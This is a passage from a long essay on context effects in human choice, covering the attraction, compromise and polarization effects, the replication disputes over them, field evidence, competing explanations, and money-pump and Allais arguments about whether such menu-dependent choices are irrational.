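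This is the *compromise effect*. Across 11 options in five product types, Simonson found that an option's share was on average 17.5 points higher in the middle than at the edge, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically reliable. The effect breaks the ratio rule badly, but it need not break regularity. The television sets had shares of 51 and 48 per cent in their most favorable menus, and regularity could still hold because these add up to less than 100.

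Simonson and Tversky's camera experiment shows why the effect is still hard to reconcile with fixed rankings. In one group, 106 people chose between a Minolta at $170 and another at $240, and half chose each. Another 115 people could also choose a Minolta at $470.

| Camera | Share with two cameras | Share with three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| $170 Minolta | 50% | 22% |
| $240 Minolta | 50% | 57% |
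| $470 Minolta | (not on offer) | 21% |

The middle camera's gain of 7 points could be chance, but the cheap camera's loss of 28 points is too large for that. If everyone has a fixed ranking, the cheap camera can lose buyers only to the new one, which just 21 per cent of people chose. Even if the other 7 points of the loss were chance, every buyer of the $470 camera would have to be someone who would otherwise have bought the cheapest. Somebody willing to pay $470 for a camera seems more likely to have the $240 one as a second choice.

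Adding a middle option sometimes shifts choices toward one extreme rather than toward the middle. Simonson and Tversky offered two dental insurance plans, one covering 50 per cent of costs for $130 a year and the other covering 90 per cent for $240, and 43 per cent of people chose the more expensive plan. When they added a plan covering 67 per cent for $195, the more expensive plan's share rose to 55 per cent and the cheapest plan's fell from 57 to 33. They call this *polarization* and found it where the options differed in quality and price. It violated regularity in five of seven tests, but the groups had only about 40 to 60 people, so each violation is weak evidence by itself.

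An added option can change choices even when it is unavailable. In Simonson's study, students chose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and the other lasting 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. When the question described only these two, 57 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. The share was 66 per cent when the question also described a 10-hour battery that was out of stock, and 40 per cent when the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours. The available options were the same in all three cases, so a theory in which choice depends only on those options cannot explain the difference.

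Options people saw earlier can have a similar influence. Simonson and Tversky had people choose between gifts of cash and coupons, in which one more coupon meant giving up $15 for some people and $5 for others. Everyone then chose between the same gifts, at $10 a coupon. Among people who had first seen coupons at $15, 47 per cent chose the gift with more cash, compared with 73 per cent of those who had seen them at $5. When the experiment was repeated with computer memory, people might reasonably have learned from the earlier options what memory usually costs, but it is harder to see what anyone could have learned about the value of a coupon from the earlier gifts.

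### The dispute of 2014

By the 2000s the attraction effect had become a staple of marketing courses and popular books. In the best-known example, from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008), adding a decoy raised the target's share in a class of business students from 32 to 84 per cent. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to replicate that result or either of the two Simonson and Tversky results they tried. They also failed to replicate an experiment by Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, which had found the attraction, similarity and compromise effects when people judged which of several rectangles was largest.

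Frederick and his colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing every attribute with a number, so they ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise recognise at least one attribute. In one, the target was grape Kool-Aid, the competitor was cherry, and the decoy was half-strength grape. The target's share fell from 53 to 39 per cent when the decoy was added. Decoys in other studies included a mouldy orange, the film *Grease 2* and an apartment with a dirty window. None of the 19 studies produced a reliable attraction effect. The target's share rose in three, by at most 5 points, and fell in 14.

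Averaged over the 19 studies, the target's share fell by about 6 points, about 6 per cent of people chose the decoy, and the competitor's share hardly changed. This matches the similarity effect, in which a new option takes share from the option it resembles.

The comparison is cleaner when the options stay the same and only the format changes. Frederick and colleagues offered gambles with the chance of winning either stated as a percentage or shown as the shaded part of a wheel, and televisions with picture quality either given as a rating or shown in photographs.

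| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 (507 people) | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheels | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 (791 people) | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

With numbers, the decoy raised the target's share by 14 to 24 points, more than in 1982. With pictures, it left the target's share unchanged or reduced it. Without a decoy, the target was more popular with pictures than with numbers in every case, so the format changed preferences about as much as the decoy did.

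A repeat of the television study with 4,033 people browsing the web is harder to interpret. Between 13 and 16 per cent of those who saw the decoy chose it. With ratings, the target's share was 29 per cent without the decoy and 28 per cent with it. Frederick and colleagues find an attraction effect here, with the target's share rising from 10 to 23 per cent, only if they assume that everyone who chose the decoy clicked at random and remove a matching number of answers from the other options.

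Across the project, the effect appeared in four of five tests that used only numbers and in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. It never appeared in the 27 tests where people experienced or perceived at least one attribute directly, and in one of those it reliably reversed.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried to produce the effect 91 times with 23 kinds of product and found a reliable effect in 11 attempts. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, report that the effect appeared in 24 per cent of the 37 attempts that used only numbers and in 4 per cent of the 54 that used words or pictures.

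Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They did not expect the effect to appear everywhere, and gave five conditions that weaken or remove it:

- People already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor.
- They do not notice that the target is better than the decoy.
- They differ widely in how much weight they give each attribute.
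- They find the decoy repellent.
- They like the decoy enough to choose it.

Several of Frederick's studies meet one of these conditions. Few people want to think about a moldy orange while choosing fruit, and in the study where the effect reliably reversed, the decoy was a bottled water called "Duck Fart". The conditions explain less well the results for the gambles and for the 240 people choosing televisions. At most 2 per cent of people chose the decoy there in either format, which suggests that they could see it was inferior. Pictures may have given people firmer preferences, but nobody measured this beforehand, and if researchers can invoke a condition after any failure to find the effect, the effect becomes too hard to disprove.

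Simonson makes a related defence in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. He argues that other things about the options usually matter more to people than dominance, so it is unsurprising that the effect often fails to appear, though he thinks it remains common where price is one of the attributes. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) take the same point as a criticism of the literature, which they say has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the target and the competitor. If so, the classic experiments show what a decoy can do to people who have almost no preference. That is enough to refute a theory in which regularity always holds, but it is of little practical use to a shopkeeper.

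### After the dispute

Later work has made the division between numbers and pictures less sharp. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that differ only in kind, such as its color. People can easily recognise an inferior amount, but whether a color is inferior is a matter of taste. This distinction would help to explain why the effect occurs in animals, which do not read ratings. It also fits the scatterplot experiments described on *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), a web page by the French research group Aviz, since scatterplots show amounts as positions without printing ratings. Two of the group's three online experiments gave good evidence of the effect, and the third, which used existing data sets, was inconclusive.

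In contrast, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, report no attraction effect when options are presented more naturally. In *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (2025), Rath and Marupudi were still re-examining whether the effect differs between numerical and perceptual choices.

Frederick and colleagues gave the name *repulsion effect* to cases where the decoy hurts the target. They thought it might be more common than attraction outside abstract experiments, though only one of their own cases was statistically reliable. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* examines when it occurs, including the suggestion that a bad decoy taints the option it resembles. A repulsion effect violates regularity only if the target loses more than the decoy gains, so that the competitor's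 share rises. If the target loses 6 points and 6 per cent of people choose the decoy, some buyers have merely moved to a similar option, and only the ratio rule has failed. In the bottled water case, the target fell from 70 to 52 per cent while 2 per cent chose the decoy, so regularity was violated.

The same distinction matters when we ask how large the attraction effect is. Castillo points out that researchers use the name both when the target gains relative to the competitor and when the target's share of all choices rises. Only the second violates regularity. Suppose people split 50 to 50 between the target and the competitor, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 40% for the competitor and 12% for the decoy. The target now leads the competitor by 8 points, but its own share has fallen by 2 points.

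In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations and analyzed relative and absolute choice shares separately. The attraction, similarity and compromise effects all robustly changed the relative shares of the original options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's absolute share. Almost all the studies arranged their options in one particular pattern, so we know little about other patterns. A 1995 meta-analysis by Timothy Heath and Subimal Chatterjee, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, had compatible results. Decoys caused violations of the ratio rule throughout, but violations of regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

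A decoy can add 10 or even 20 percentage points to an option's share when people compare two unfamiliar products on two numerical scales and have no strong preference. Across the literature, the outright gain in share is small, and with food, drink, films and photographs it is usually zero or negative. The ratio rule fails almost everywhere researchers have looked, as the bus example suggests, but violations of regularity occur only in limited conditions.

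### Real purchases

In most of these experiments nobody paid for anything, but Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino studied actual sales on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay illustrators and other creators a monthly subscription. Creators design their own plans, and some add a decoy. For example, a creator might offer a modest reward for 300 yen a month, a better one for 500 yen, and the 500-yen reward again for 1,000 yen.

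The researchers first compared creators who had chosen to add a decoy with creators who had not. In a sample of 10,000 users, the odds that a new subscriber chose the target over the cheaper plan were 1.7 times as high when there was a decoy. Three months earlier, before any of the decoys were added, the two groups had shown no clear difference. But creators who added a decoy may also have changed other things, such as how hard they promoted the better reward.

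To deal with this, Kato and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on creators with two plans. They emailed 7,584 of them to suggest adding a decoy and left the other 994 alone. Only 4.4 per cent of the emailed creators added one, against 0.9 per cent of the rest. From this small difference, the researchers estimated that a decoy raised sales by about 5.7 per cent for creators in the middle half of the sales range. They found no reliable gain for those above or below.

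This is weak evidence. The 5.7 per cent comes from a coefficient of 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which would mean that sales grew more than 300-fold. The method divides the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in how many added a decoy, which is about 0.035, so it magnifies any chance difference nearly thirty times. The analysis also leaves out creators who had no sales after the emails, but the emails may have affected which creators had sales. The gain came from more subscribers, with no reliable change in spending per subscriber, whereas an attraction effect should move subscribers from the cheap plan to the more expensive one. A fan may also pay 1,000 yen for a 500-yen reward out of generosity, using the supposed decoy as a way to give more.

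Better field evidence comes from diamonds, which resemble the laboratory options in that sellers describe them by price and a few standard grades. Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner (2020) followed sales at a large online jeweller, where some diamonds happened to be worse than others on every listed grade and no cheaper. They estimated that shoppers noticed this only 11 to 25 per cent of the time. When shoppers did notice, the better diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate, and the researchers estimated that the effect raised the jeweller's gross profit by 14.3 per cent overall. These estimates depend on a statistical model of what shoppers noticed, which was not observed directly. They agree with one of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions, and they suggest that a decoy can matter commercially even when most shoppers don't recognise it as one.

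## Explanations of why the menu matters

Researchers have two broad kinds of explanation for how a decoy that hardly anyone buys can affect the choice between the other options. Either the decoy changes how much each attribute counts, or it changes the procedure people use to choose. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, designed an experiment to separate the two, and neither accounted for all of his results.

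### The range of each attribute

Huber and colleagues suggested that people judge a difference against the range on offer. In the 1982 beer example, the target costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while the competitor costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Without a decoy, the ratings run from 50 to 70, so the competitor's 20-point lead covers the whole range. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 widens the range to 30 points, and the same lead then covers two thirds of it. The decoy doesn't change the price range, so the target's 80-cent advantage still covers all of it.

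Suppose a shopper cares equally about two attributes of beer and scores each beer on each one, from 0 for the worst on the menu to 1 for the best.

| Beer | Price score | Quality score without decoy | Total without decoy | Quality score with decoy | Total with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Competitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoy | 1 | (not on offer) | (not on offer) | 0 | 1 |

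The decoy breaks the tie in the target's favor. A decoy with a rating of 30 would stretch the range to 40 points and raise the target's total to 1.5, so if range explained the effect, worse decoys should work better. But Huber and colleagues found in 1982 that the target gained 13 points on average with either decoy, and they concluded that range could not be the whole explanation.

Castillo tested the prediction with gambles for real money. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, the target was a 50 per cent chance of $20 and the competitor a 30 per cent chance of $33, so the prizes were $13 apart. A decoy with a prize of $7 would double that range. Castillo's decoys that doubled the range had no more effect than ordinary ones. He also tried decoys that doubled the range but were worse than both gambles, which should have worked just as well if range were all that mattered.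 They had the opposite effect. People gave more weight to the attribute whose range had grown, so a decoy with a very low prize made the gamble with the higher prize more popular.

In the "relative thinking" model of the economists Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein, a wider range of values makes an attribute count for less, as in the beer table. In the "focusing" model of Botond Kőszegi and Ádám Szeidl, it makes the attribute count for more. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, compared the two by varying the prices of better and worse versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range led participants to buy more, as relative thinking predicts, and adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17 per cent. Range therefore affects choices in some settings,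 but we can't yet predict in which direction.

### Comparing options in pairs

Huber and colleagues also suggested that people might compare the options two at a time and choose the one that wins most often. With two beers, each wins on one attribute and loses on the other. Suppose a decoy is added at $1.80 with a quality rating of 40. The target beats it on quality and ties with it on price, while the competitor beats it on quality but loses on price. The target now has two wins and one loss, and the competitor has two wins and two losses.

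We can compare both explanations with the four decoy positions from 1982. The last column averages over all six products, and the other two columns use the beer example.

| Decoy | Target's lead on range scores | Target's lead on wins minus losses | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80, rating 40 | 0.33 | 1 | 13 points |
| $1.80, rating 30 | 0.50 | 1 | 13 points |
| $2.20, rating 40 | 0.33 | 2 | 8 points |
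| $2.20, rating 50 | 0 | 1 | 4 points |

Counting wins correctly predicts that the first two decoys work equally well, but it also predicts that the third works best and the fourth works as well as the first. Range explains the fourth better, because that decoy leaves both ranges unchanged and had no statistically reliable effect. Huber and colleagues thought the third might have done less well because people had to look at both attributes to see that it was inferior, but the only statistically reliable difference among the decoys was between the fourth and the first two.

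People might also compare options in sequence. If a shopper first compares the competitor with the decoy and picks the decoy for its price, that eliminates the competitor, and the target then easily beats the decoy. Or the shopper may make only the easiest comparison, between the target and the decoy.

Tversky and Simonson later published a formal model of pairwise comparison in which an option's score against a rival is its advantage divided by the sum of its advantage and disadvantage. If 80 cents matters as much as 20 rating points, the target and the competitor score 0.5 against each other. The target scores 1 against the decoy because it has no disadvantage, while the competitor scores 30/(30 + 20) = 0.6. Lowering the decoy's rating to 30 leaves the target's score at 1 but raises the competitor's to 0.67, so in this model making the decoy worse slightly weakens the effect.

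### Choosing by reasons

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify to themselves or others. The decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is better than the decoy however anyone weighs price against quality.

If this is right, the effect should be stronger when people expect to defend their choices. Simonson told some of his students that the class would see and evaluate their choices by name, and promised the others confidentiality. On average, an option's share was 41 points higher with its own decoy than with its rival's decoy among students who expected an audience, and 24 points higher among the rest. With a decoy, the $2.80 beer's share was 87 per cent when students expected an audience and 67 per cent when they didn't, but the $1.90 beer's share was 44 and 42 per cent. Simonson thought the students expected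 the class to approve of the better beer.

He then had 21 graduate students think aloud while choosing. One had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 and its variety only 4. This student first picked the nearest supermarket, but switched to a second after noticing that it was closer than a third and had more items. When students chose the target without first declaring one attribute more important, only 39 per cent of their choices matched their earlier importance ratings, compared with more than 80 per cent of the other choices.

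Choosing by reasons also explains why a decoy works only if people notice that another option dominates it. Each option in *Choice Based on Reasons* had only two attributes, but *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no decoy effect among lotteries with three outcomes each, perhaps because it was harder to see that one lottery was worse than another. That is a guess made after the result. The paper also suggests that the decoy may have drawn attention to the competitor's top prize, which was the largest.

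In 1993 Eldar Shafir, Simonson and Tversky extended the idea to other decisions, such as putting off a choice when the reasons conflict. But reasons can't be the only cause of the attraction effect. Castillo lists reports of it in birds, bees, frogs and slime moulds, which don't justify their choices to anyone. He also found that decoys worse than both gambles changed people's choices, even though they gave no reason to prefer either gamble.

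### Avoiding extremes

The compromise effect is a problem for the range explanation. Among Simonson's television sets, each extra point of picture rating costs $10.20. Adding the $503 set to the $299 and $350 sets quadruples the ranges of both price and rating. All three sets then tie with a range score of 1, so the explanation does not predict a preference for the middle one.

Simonson and Tversky's explanation is *extremeness aversion*: an option's disadvantages loom larger than its advantages, and a middle option has no large disadvantages. We can work this out by counting $10.20 as one rating point and counting every disadvantage twice. Compared with the $350 set, the $299 set is 5 points better on price and 5 worse on quality, which gives 5 − 10 = −5. The totals over all pairs are:

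- $299 set: −5 − 20 = −25
- $350 set: −5 − 15 = −20
- $503 set: −15 − 20 = −35

The middle set scores highest, although the first two tied at −5 when they were the only options. If the third set is the $146 one instead, the $299 set becomes the middle option and scores highest. Explaining the polarization that Simonson and Tversky found with insurance plans requires a further assumption, that people mind choosing the lowest-quality option more than choosing the most expensive one.

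The idea that people choose by looking for reasons explains the compromise effect less well than the attraction effect. Students thought others would be less likely to criticise a middle choice, but no more likely to find it easy to justify. Some described people who choose the middle option as "wishy washy". Expecting an audience made no reliable difference to the compromise effect in Simonson's main experiment.

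Tserenjigmid (2016), in *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory*, derives both effects from one assumption. People measure each option from the worst value of each attribute on the menu, and the first steps up from the worst count for more than later ones. Suppose that the value of a gain is its square root, and that 80 cents is again worth 20 rating points. Without a decoy, each beer is worth √20 = 4.47. When the decoy lowers the worst rating to 40, the values are

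target: √20 + √10 = 7.63

competitor: √30 = 5.48.

The target gains its first 10 points above the new worst rating, which are worth 3.16, while the competitor's lead over the worst grows from 20 points to 30, which adds only 1.01. With the televisions, the middle set is worth √15 + √5 = 6.11 and each extreme is worth √20 = 4.47. The theory needs few assumptions, but it implies that a worse decoy should help the target more and that it shouldn't matter whether the competitor also dominates the decoy. Castillo's results contradict both.

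### What people notice

A decoy could also work by directing attention, without changing anyone's opinion of the options. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) proposes that noticing one option brings related options to mind, and that the target and decoy are related because one dominates the other. Suppose a shopper prefers the target but notices each beer only half the time. With two beers, the shopper considers the target half the time. With the decoy present, noticing either the decoy or the target is enough, so the shopper considers the target three quarters of the time, even though their ranking of the beers hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to a decoy that people can see but not choose.

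Tserenjigmid, with Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, adapted Luce's ratio rule to the order in which people perceive options. Each option has a weight, as in Luce's theory, but the chooser considers the options one by one and reaches a later option only after passing over the earlier ones. Take the diner whose weights are 6 for apple pie, 3 for blueberry and 1 for cherry, and suppose that the diner notices them in that order. From apple and blueberry, the diner takes apple with probability 6/9. Otherwise the diner considers blueberry and takes it with probability 3/9, so the chance of ordering blueberry is

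3/9 × 3/9 = 11 per cent.

When there is also cherry pie, it is

4/10 × 3/10 = 12 per cent.

Cherry competes with both pies, but it also makes the diner more likely to pass over apple and get as far as blueberry. If *u* stands for an option's weight, *x* for the option noticed first, *y* for the target and *z* for the decoy, the target gains whenever

u(*x*)² > u(*y*) × [u(*y*) + u(*z*)],

provided that passing over everything has no weight of its own.

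Under this theory, an added option can never raise the share of the option noticed first. If people notice the cheaper and more familiar brand first, this would fit the finding that decoys violate regularity only when they help the higher-quality brand. Simonson's beer results are harder to explain, since each beer gained from its own decoy. That could happen only if different students noticed the beers in different orders. Researchers also infer the order from the same choices the theory explains, so the theory needs independent evidence of what people look at first.

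Attention can move between attributes as well as between options. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports that a decoy is more likely to hurt the target when every option is extremely good on the target's better attribute. If all the beers are very cheap, people may class them all as cheap and choose by quality, which favours the competitor. The explanations based on range or counting wins don't predict this.

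### Attributes as voters

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, October 2026) models a person who pays only partial attention to each attribute. Each attribute gives a fixed ranking of the options. Under the paper's *additive rule*, an option gets points for its place in each ranking (3, 2 and 1 when there are three options). To get the probability of choosing an option, the rule multiplies its points from each attribute by the attention that attribute receives, adds the results, then divides by the number of attributes and by the total points each attribute awards. Any probability left over is the chance of choosing nothing.

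Suppose price receives attention 0.6 and quality 0.9, and the decoy costs $2.20 and has a rating of 40. The ranking by price is target, decoy, competitor, and the ranking by quality is competitor, target, decoy.

| Beer | Chance of being chosen from two | Chance of being chosen from three |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 35% | (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 12 = 30% |
| Competitor | (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 6 = 40% | (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9) / 12 = 27.5% |
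| Decoy | (not on offer) | (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 12 = 17.5% |

Adding a third beer shifts the lead from the competitor to the target exactly when price gets less attention than quality but more than half as much.

The additive rule is in effect a Borda count in which each attribute is a voter and more noticeable attributes have more votes. The decoy falls between the target and the competitor in the price ranking, just as a losing candidate can fall between two others in a voter's ranking. One person's choice can therefore depend on the menu for the same reason that a club's can, even though the order of the target and the competitor on each attribute stays the same.

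The effect of a decoy depends on how the person combines the attributes. Basu Mallik and colleagues also study a *multiplicative rule*, which rewards an option only for the attributes on which it ranks first. They compare it to a family choosing a house, where each member's opinion is like an attribute and each member has a veto. Under this rule, a decoy can produce a reversal only if it changes which attributes the person considers. With the same levels of attention, the person would also choose none of the three beers 78 per cent of the time.

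The additive rule explains only part of the evidence. The target overtakes the competitor, but its own share falls from 35 to 30 per cent. Under this rule, adding a third option to a pair can never raise the share of either original, so the rule can't reproduce the violations of regularity that made the 1982 experiment famous. The decoy's share under the rule is also 17.5 per cent, when only about 2 per cent of Huber and colleagues' students chose one. The rule can't make a compromise the most popular option either. An option that comes second on both attributes beats one extreme only if quality gets more attention than price, and beating the other extreme requires the reverse.

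### Limits on what neurons can represent

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, or faster than a few hundred times a second. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, argue that neurons representing prices or prizes must therefore adjust to the available options, spreading their limited firing rates between the worst value and the best. This would give the range explanation a physical cause. Adjusting to the range also takes less computation than comparing every pair of options, since ten options make 45 pairs but each attribute's range is set by only two values.

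For each participant, Soltani and colleagues found a risky gamble that the person liked as much as a 70 per cent chance of $20. Participants then saw both gambles and a decoy for eight seconds. One of the three disappeared, usually the decoy, and they had two seconds to choose between the other two. People chose a gamble more often when the decoy was worse than it and less often when the decoy was better. Decoys close to a gamble had no reliable effect, while distant ones had a strong effect, as the range explanation predicts and Tversky and Simonson's model does not.

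This conflicts with the results from 1982 and with Castillo's, where stretching the range further added nothing. Perhaps a decoy has to be far enough away for people to notice it, and any extra distance makes little difference. Soltani and colleagues measured choices, so their evidence about neurons is indirect.

In another theory, *divisive normalisation*, the brain divides each value by the total value on offer. The best of three options worth 10, 8 and 6 would then be represented as 10/24, and the best of two options worth 10 and 6 as 10/16. If the brain uses the range, the best option has the same value in both cases. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, participants learned the values of options in sets that varied in size and range, and the results contradicted divisive normalisation and supported range normalisation. However, the experiments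 tested learning from rewards, which differs from choosing a beer from a list. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* notes that researchers still disagree about the computation behind decoy effects, partly because most experiments have tested only a few fixed decoy positions.

### Which explanations extend to lotteries

Most of these explanations don't cover violations of the independence axiom. Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 3 offered 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and Problem 4 divided both probabilities by four. In each problem, one option has the higher probability and the other has the larger prize, so each leads by the full range on one attribute. Range scores are therefore the same in both problems, which implies that people should not switch between them. Models in which people overlook options or notice them in a certain order don't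 explain why dividing the probabilities should matter. Choosing by reasons might be extended to cover it, since certainty is a good argument for an option, but the dominance argument doesn't apply because neither lottery dominates the other.

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer intended their salience theory to explain choices like Allais's. They assume that people overweight the outcomes that stand out most when comparing what each lottery would pay in the same state of the world. Castillo points out that this theory makes no prediction for his gambles, because no two of them pay out in the same state. Decision weights, as in prospect theory, account for the lotteries but not for the decoys, while most of the explanations above have the opposite limitation.

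The theory that people compare options attribute by attribute comes closest to explaining both. In Tserenjigmid's version, a person weighs the advantage in prize against the advantage in probability. Expected utility is the special case in which only ratios matter, so it predicts the same choice in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, where the ratio of the probabilities is the same. Someone who also responds to the difference between the probabilities may switch to the larger prize in Problem 4, because the difference is only 5 percentage points there, compared with 20 in Problem 3.

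The same habit can produce cycles. Tversky found in 1969 that some people prefer a 7/24 chance of $5 to a 9/24 chance of $4.50, and prefer that to an 11/24 chance of $4, but prefer the last gamble to the first. Neighbouring probabilities look alike, so these people choose the larger prize, but the gap between the first and last is too large to ignore, so they choose the higher probability. Anyone with such a cycle must also violate menu independence.

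## Whether violations are mistakes, and which choices should count

People with circular preferences, like some of Tversky's subjects who chose between gambles, are the easiest to accuse of a mistake, because a trader could charge them for a series of swaps that leaves them with what they had at the start.

### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

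Suppose the drinker has the cup with one lump. A trader offers to swap it for three lumps, then the three for two, and then the two for one if the drinker adds a penny. The drinker prefers the new cup each time, accepts every offer, and ends up with the original cup and a penny less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and many of them conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument has four premises:

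- If a person prefers one thing to another, there is some small amount they would give up to get it.
- The person knows the whole series of offers in advance, so the trader isn't simply exploiting their ignorance.
- At each step, the person compares only what they can still get.
- Preferences are irrational if they lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for nothing.

A drinker who knows the offers in advance can avoid losing money in this version. They can see that once they hold the cup with two lumps, they will pay a penny to get back to one. Accepting two lumps therefore means ending up with one lump and a penny less, and they prefer three lumps to that, so they stop at three.

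Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the offers. The drinker again starts with one lump, and trading ends as soon as they accept an offer. The trader first offers to end the trading for a penny, leaving the drinker with the cup they have. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers two lumps, and if they refuse again, three. The drinker would accept three lumps if they reached the last offer. Knowing this, they would accept two lumps, which they prefer to three. Foreseeing this, they pay the penny at the start, because they prefer one lump to two even at that price. Yet they could have kept their cup without paying by refusing every offer.

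The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another response, which is to be resolute. The drinker decides at the start to refuse every offer and then does so. This rejects the premise that only the remaining options matter. It also requires the drinker, when the trader offers three lumps, to turn down a cup they prefer to their own in order to stick to a plan. Gustafsson thinks this is too much to require. I find the repaired argument convincing against cycles, but it shows only that the drinker should give up at least one of the three preferences, not which one.

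The argument is also weaker against violations of menu independence that involve no cycle. When only two crops are available, the farmer who minimises maximum regret chooses *C* over *A*, *A* over *B* and *C* over *B*. Those choices form a consistent ranking, but he plants *B* when all three are available. A trader can't exploit that by offering to swap one crop for another. To make money from Morgenbesser, the waitress would have to change the menu, charging him a dime to switch to blueberry when cherry pie appears and another dime to switch back to apple when the cherry sells out. If he knew that the cherry pie would sell out before he ate, he wouldn't pay the first dime.

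### A coin toss against Allais

A similar argument applies to the independence axiom. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses it against people who make the popular choices in Allais's problem. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

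Suppose a coin toss decides which of these choices a person will face, and in each one the option they prefer costs a dollar more. If their preferences are worth a dollar to them, they will pay whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, their chances are as follows.

| Prize | If they will pay after heads or tails | If they will pay after neither |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | ½ × 10% = 5% | ½ × 10% + 0 = 5% |
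| $1 million | ½ × 100% = 50% | ½ × 89% + ½ × 11% = 50% |
| Nothing | ½ × 90% = 45% | ½ × 1% + ½ × 89% = 45% |

The chances are identical, so paying the dollar gains this person nothing. Before the toss, they would rather not pay, but after it they pay every time.

The comparison of the two plans assumes only that a plan is worse if it has the same probabilities but leaves a person a dollar poorer in every outcome. People who dislike risk can accept this. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences as reasonable, accepts an even stronger principle.

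A defender of those preferences can again be resolute and stick to the plan of not paying. They can also question whether a coin toss that nobody will ever arrange shows anything wrong with their choices in the situations they do face. Gustafsson assumes that rational preferences would not force a person into this kind of conflict in any possible situation. Someone who finds Allais's choices sensible has little reason to accept this assumption unless they already think preferences should fit together in this way.

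### Good reasons to care about the menu

People sometimes have obvious reasons for violating menu independence. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man who wanders into a modest restaurant in an unfamiliar city. The waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4. In a good restaurant he would order the steak, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he switches to steak because he thinks a kitchen that can prepare such dishes can probably cook a steak properly.

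His tastes have not changed. The longer menu gave him evidence about the steak, just as the cherry pie might have given Morgenbesser evidence about the blueberry. Luce and Raiffa therefore meant menu independence to apply only when the menu carries no such information.

People can violate menu independence out of politeness, without learning anything from the menu. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple from the fruit basket but takes nothing if only one is left. Adding a second apple leads the guest to take the first, even though it was already available, which violates menu independence.

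A natural reply is that we have described the options badly. The guest is choosing between *taking the last apple* and taking nothing. Taking one of two apples is a different option, so the guest hasn't reversed any preference. Similarly, the man in the restaurant is choosing between salmon and a steak of uncertain quality, and hearing about the snails changes that uncertainty.

The reply works for both examples, but it can excuse any choice. If the description of each option includes everything else on offer, no option ever appears on two menus, so nobody can violate menu independence. All 24 possible choice rules for three pies would then satisfy it, instead of six. Morgenbesser could explain that he likes blueberry pie when cherry is also available. The coffee drinker could refuse to pay the penny, saying that a cup is worse when they could have had it for less.

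Gustafsson proposes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. A guest may reasonably care whether an apple is the last one, so taking the last apple and taking one of several are different outcomes. Caring whether the kitchen has a cherry pie that nobody will eat is much harder to defend, once we know that its presence gives no information about the other pies.

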